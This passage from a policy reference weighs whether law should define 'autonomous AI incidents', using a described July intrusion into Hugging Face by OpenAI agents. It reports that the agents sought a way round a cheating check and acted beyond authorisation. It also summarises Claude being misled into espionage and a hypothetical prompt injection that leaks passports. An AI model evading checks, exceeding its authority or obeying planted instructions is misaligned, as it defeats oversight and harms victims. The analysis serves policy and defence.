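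Companies could also benefit from such preparation. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that closed AI models, which people can use only through their developers' services, refused to help Hugging Face defend itself, and that an open model helped instead. A closed model can't easily distinguish a defender analysing malicious code from a criminal writing it. If an agency could certify that a company was the victim of a recognised incident, developers could agree in advance to lift these restrictions for the company's security staff.

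The third difference is that deterrence has no obvious target, because nobody orders autonomous misbehaviour. Threatening developers may make them more careful beforehand, but it does little to influence agents that have already escaped human control.

Gruetzemacher thinks strong defences could deter an AI system itself by making a takeover look too uncertain. The July agents give some reason to doubt this, because the penalty they expected for cheating led them to look for a way round the check. A system that expects a penalty but sees a way to avoid it may behave worse than one that expects no penalty.

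### Why a category could be unnecessary or harmful

Laws that apply to an emergency whatever its cause already cover much of what responders need. Ortega notes, for example, that US aviation authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001, long before investigators had established who was behind the attacks.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has adopted the same four-stage system for AI emergencies that China uses for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents.

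Under existing US law, authorities cannot inspect a developer's records unless they suspect a crime, and they cannot halt a dangerous test. But a legislature could create both powers for any AI system that endangers outsiders, whether or not a person intended the harm.

Classifying an event also takes time. Trend Micro, a security company, slightly overstates the difficulty when it argues that defenders can't distinguish an accidental intruder from a hostile one because system logs record behaviour and not intent. Defenders can infer something about an intruder's aim from logs, but nobody could tell from Hugging Face's logs whether a person had set that aim. An official who had to find that out before acting would have waited until at least 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

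People could also abuse the category. Both governments and criminals have reasons to claim that an AI acted alone. A criminal, for example, might make a theft look like the work of a runaway agent in the hope of a less aggressive investigation.

Another concern is that the label will excuse the company. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, summarised the message of "going rogue" as "it's not us to blame, it's the model". Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University quoted in Haggstrom's *Going rogue*, attributes any failure to the people who relaxed the security controls and underestimated what the model could do.

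Calling the event an accident can also give the company an excuse. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some failures are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another. This fits OpenAI's overloaded services and missed alerts quite well. But if an accident was bound to happen, a company can say that nobody could have prevented it, which is at least as good an excuse as blaming a rogue model.

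Publicly blaming its models for the intrusion has not protected OpenAI from legal pressure so far. *The Great Misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026) reports that 15 attorneys general told the company weeks later to preserve all its material on the incident. California's AB 316 already prevents developers from arguing in defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko told The Register that "AI did it" is not a legal excuse, according to The Next Web. The danger that a separate category would help companies avoid blame is probably greater outside court, because a government that depends on an AI company might welcome a reason not to blame it.

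### A response label that decides nothing about liability

Lawmakers could create a label that an official would use only to start certain emergency measures, while courts would decide separately who was responsible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that AI companies can be responsible for their models' behaviour even when they don't fully control it. Emergency plans are still needed when a company is responsible.

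International aviation rules require countries to investigate near misses as well as crashes. The aim is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, a claimant can't use the NTSB's report on an accident in a lawsuit for damages, but courts can admit investigators' factual reports. An AI law could similarly bar both sides from citing an incident's category as evidence, while leaving the developer's logs and messages available to victims and prosecutors.

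The label could trigger three duties for the organisation running the agents:

- stop every run that might be involved, and search past runs for similar conduct
- preserve the logs, the written reasoning and a copy of the model
- name a person whom victims and officials can reach at any hour.

The second duty would have helped METR, which couldn't test the research model that OpenAI had deactivated. A company can keep a model's weights in secure storage without running it.

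An official should be able to apply the label on reasonable suspicion and withdraw it later, and any criminal investigation should continue in the meantime. This would reduce the harm from a wrong first guess, but it would not stop a company from quoting the label in a press release. A neutral name such as "AI containment incident" would help a little, because it draws attention to whoever was supposed to contain the model, while "rogue AI event" suggests that the model is to blame.

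### A candidate definition

A label needs a definition that officials can apply. The following one is this reference's own construction and doesn't come from any law or published proposal. An event is an *autonomous AI incident* if there are reasonable grounds to believe that all five of these elements are present:

1. **Harm:** an AI system's conduct has harmed someone, or probably will unless somebody stops it.
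2. **Choice of steps:** the system chose the harmful steps as it ran, and no person had written them in advance.
3. **Goal:** the steps served some outcome, and the system tried other ways to reach it when something blocked the first.
4. **No authority:** neither the developer nor the user had authorised the conduct.
5. **No human purpose:** no person, inside or outside the organisation, ordered the harmful conduct or wanted it.

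The definition doesn't require the AI system to deceive anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These are useful to watch for, but the July agents wrote very little about hiding from humans, so a definition that required deception might exclude them.

The definition also does not require a permanent escape. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the economist Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves, as in July, from a "rogue AI" that has left its servers and is evading human control. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits the July incident if it means conduct far beyond what OpenAI intended. The definition is closer to Hobbhahn's usage because, if it required a permanent escape, an incident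 would not count until containment had become much harder.

### Five test cases

The Hugging Face intrusion is the obvious first test. The other four cases each resemble it in some way but have a different cause.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025 and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets, told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, and approved the main decisions.

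On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

The Morris worm of 1988 spread by methods that its author had programmed and did far more damage than he wanted.

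In the last case, which is hypothetical, a travel company's AI agent reads instructions that an outsider has hidden on a hotel's web page and sends the outsider scans of customers' passports.

| Case | Harm | Choice of steps | Goal | No authority | No human purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Included |
| GTG-1002 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No, the users ordered it | No | Excluded |
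| CrowdStrike | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Excluded |
| Morris worm | Yes | No | No | Partly, as Morris intended the break-ins | Partly | Excluded |
| Hijacked agent | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No, the outsider wanted it | Excluded |

The definition classifies the GTG-1002 campaign and the CrowdStrike outage correctly. The campaign was an attack with people behind it whom responders could pursue, even though Claude did most of the work. The outage was an accident, and the faulty update stopped spreading once CrowdStrike withdrew the file.

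The definition excludes the hijacked agent because an outsider wanted the passports, but the travel company needs almost the same response as OpenAI did in July. It has to stop the agent, preserve its logs and check whether its other agents have read the same page. Excluding the Morris worm is a similar but less serious mistake. Its copies were also running on machines across the country and its author couldn't stop them, though defenders now have well-established ways to deal with worms.

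A more serious fault is that the definition depends on facts that may not be known when the label is needed. On 16 July, Hugging Face's logs supported only the first three of the five elements. The company did not know what the agents' developer had authorised or whether a person wanted the break-in. A victim of GTG-1002 would have seen much the same in its logs. On 21 July, the Hugging Face intrusion met all five elements, as far as anyone knew. An official applying the definition strictly could not have used the label until somebody had identified OpenAI, even though finding the operator was one of the main reasons to have a label.

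Vague orders and mixed motives also make the definition harder to apply. If officials deliberately kept their orders for an attack vague, the attack would appear to meet the fifth element when it doesn't. If a thief orders an agent to steal money and the agent also disables a hospital's computers on its own initiative, the thief wanted only the theft, so investigators would have to apply the definition to each act separately.

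The first element also has no minimum, so an agent that deleted one colleague's file could qualify. The European exercises suggest that a government would need to set a threshold beforehand. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules for financial companies, which use criteria such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of over 24 hours. A threshold for AI agents would also have to cover dangerous access that has not yet caused damage.

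One way to correct the timing problem is to apply the label as soon as there are reasonable grounds for the first three elements, and investigate the other two afterwards. The label would have covered the Hugging Face incident from the first day. It would also cover GTG-1002 and the hijacked agent. That seems acceptable, because Anthropic had to find and close the group's accounts, and preserving Claude's logs would help investigators catch the people involved.

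But this broader label covers harm by adaptive AI agents, whoever is behind them, so it no longer separates autonomous misbehaviour from attacks. For containment, it is probably more useful to separate harm by such agents from other kinds of harm. Whether a person wanted the harm would still matter in the first days if a government were considering retaliation, as the players in RAND's exercise were.
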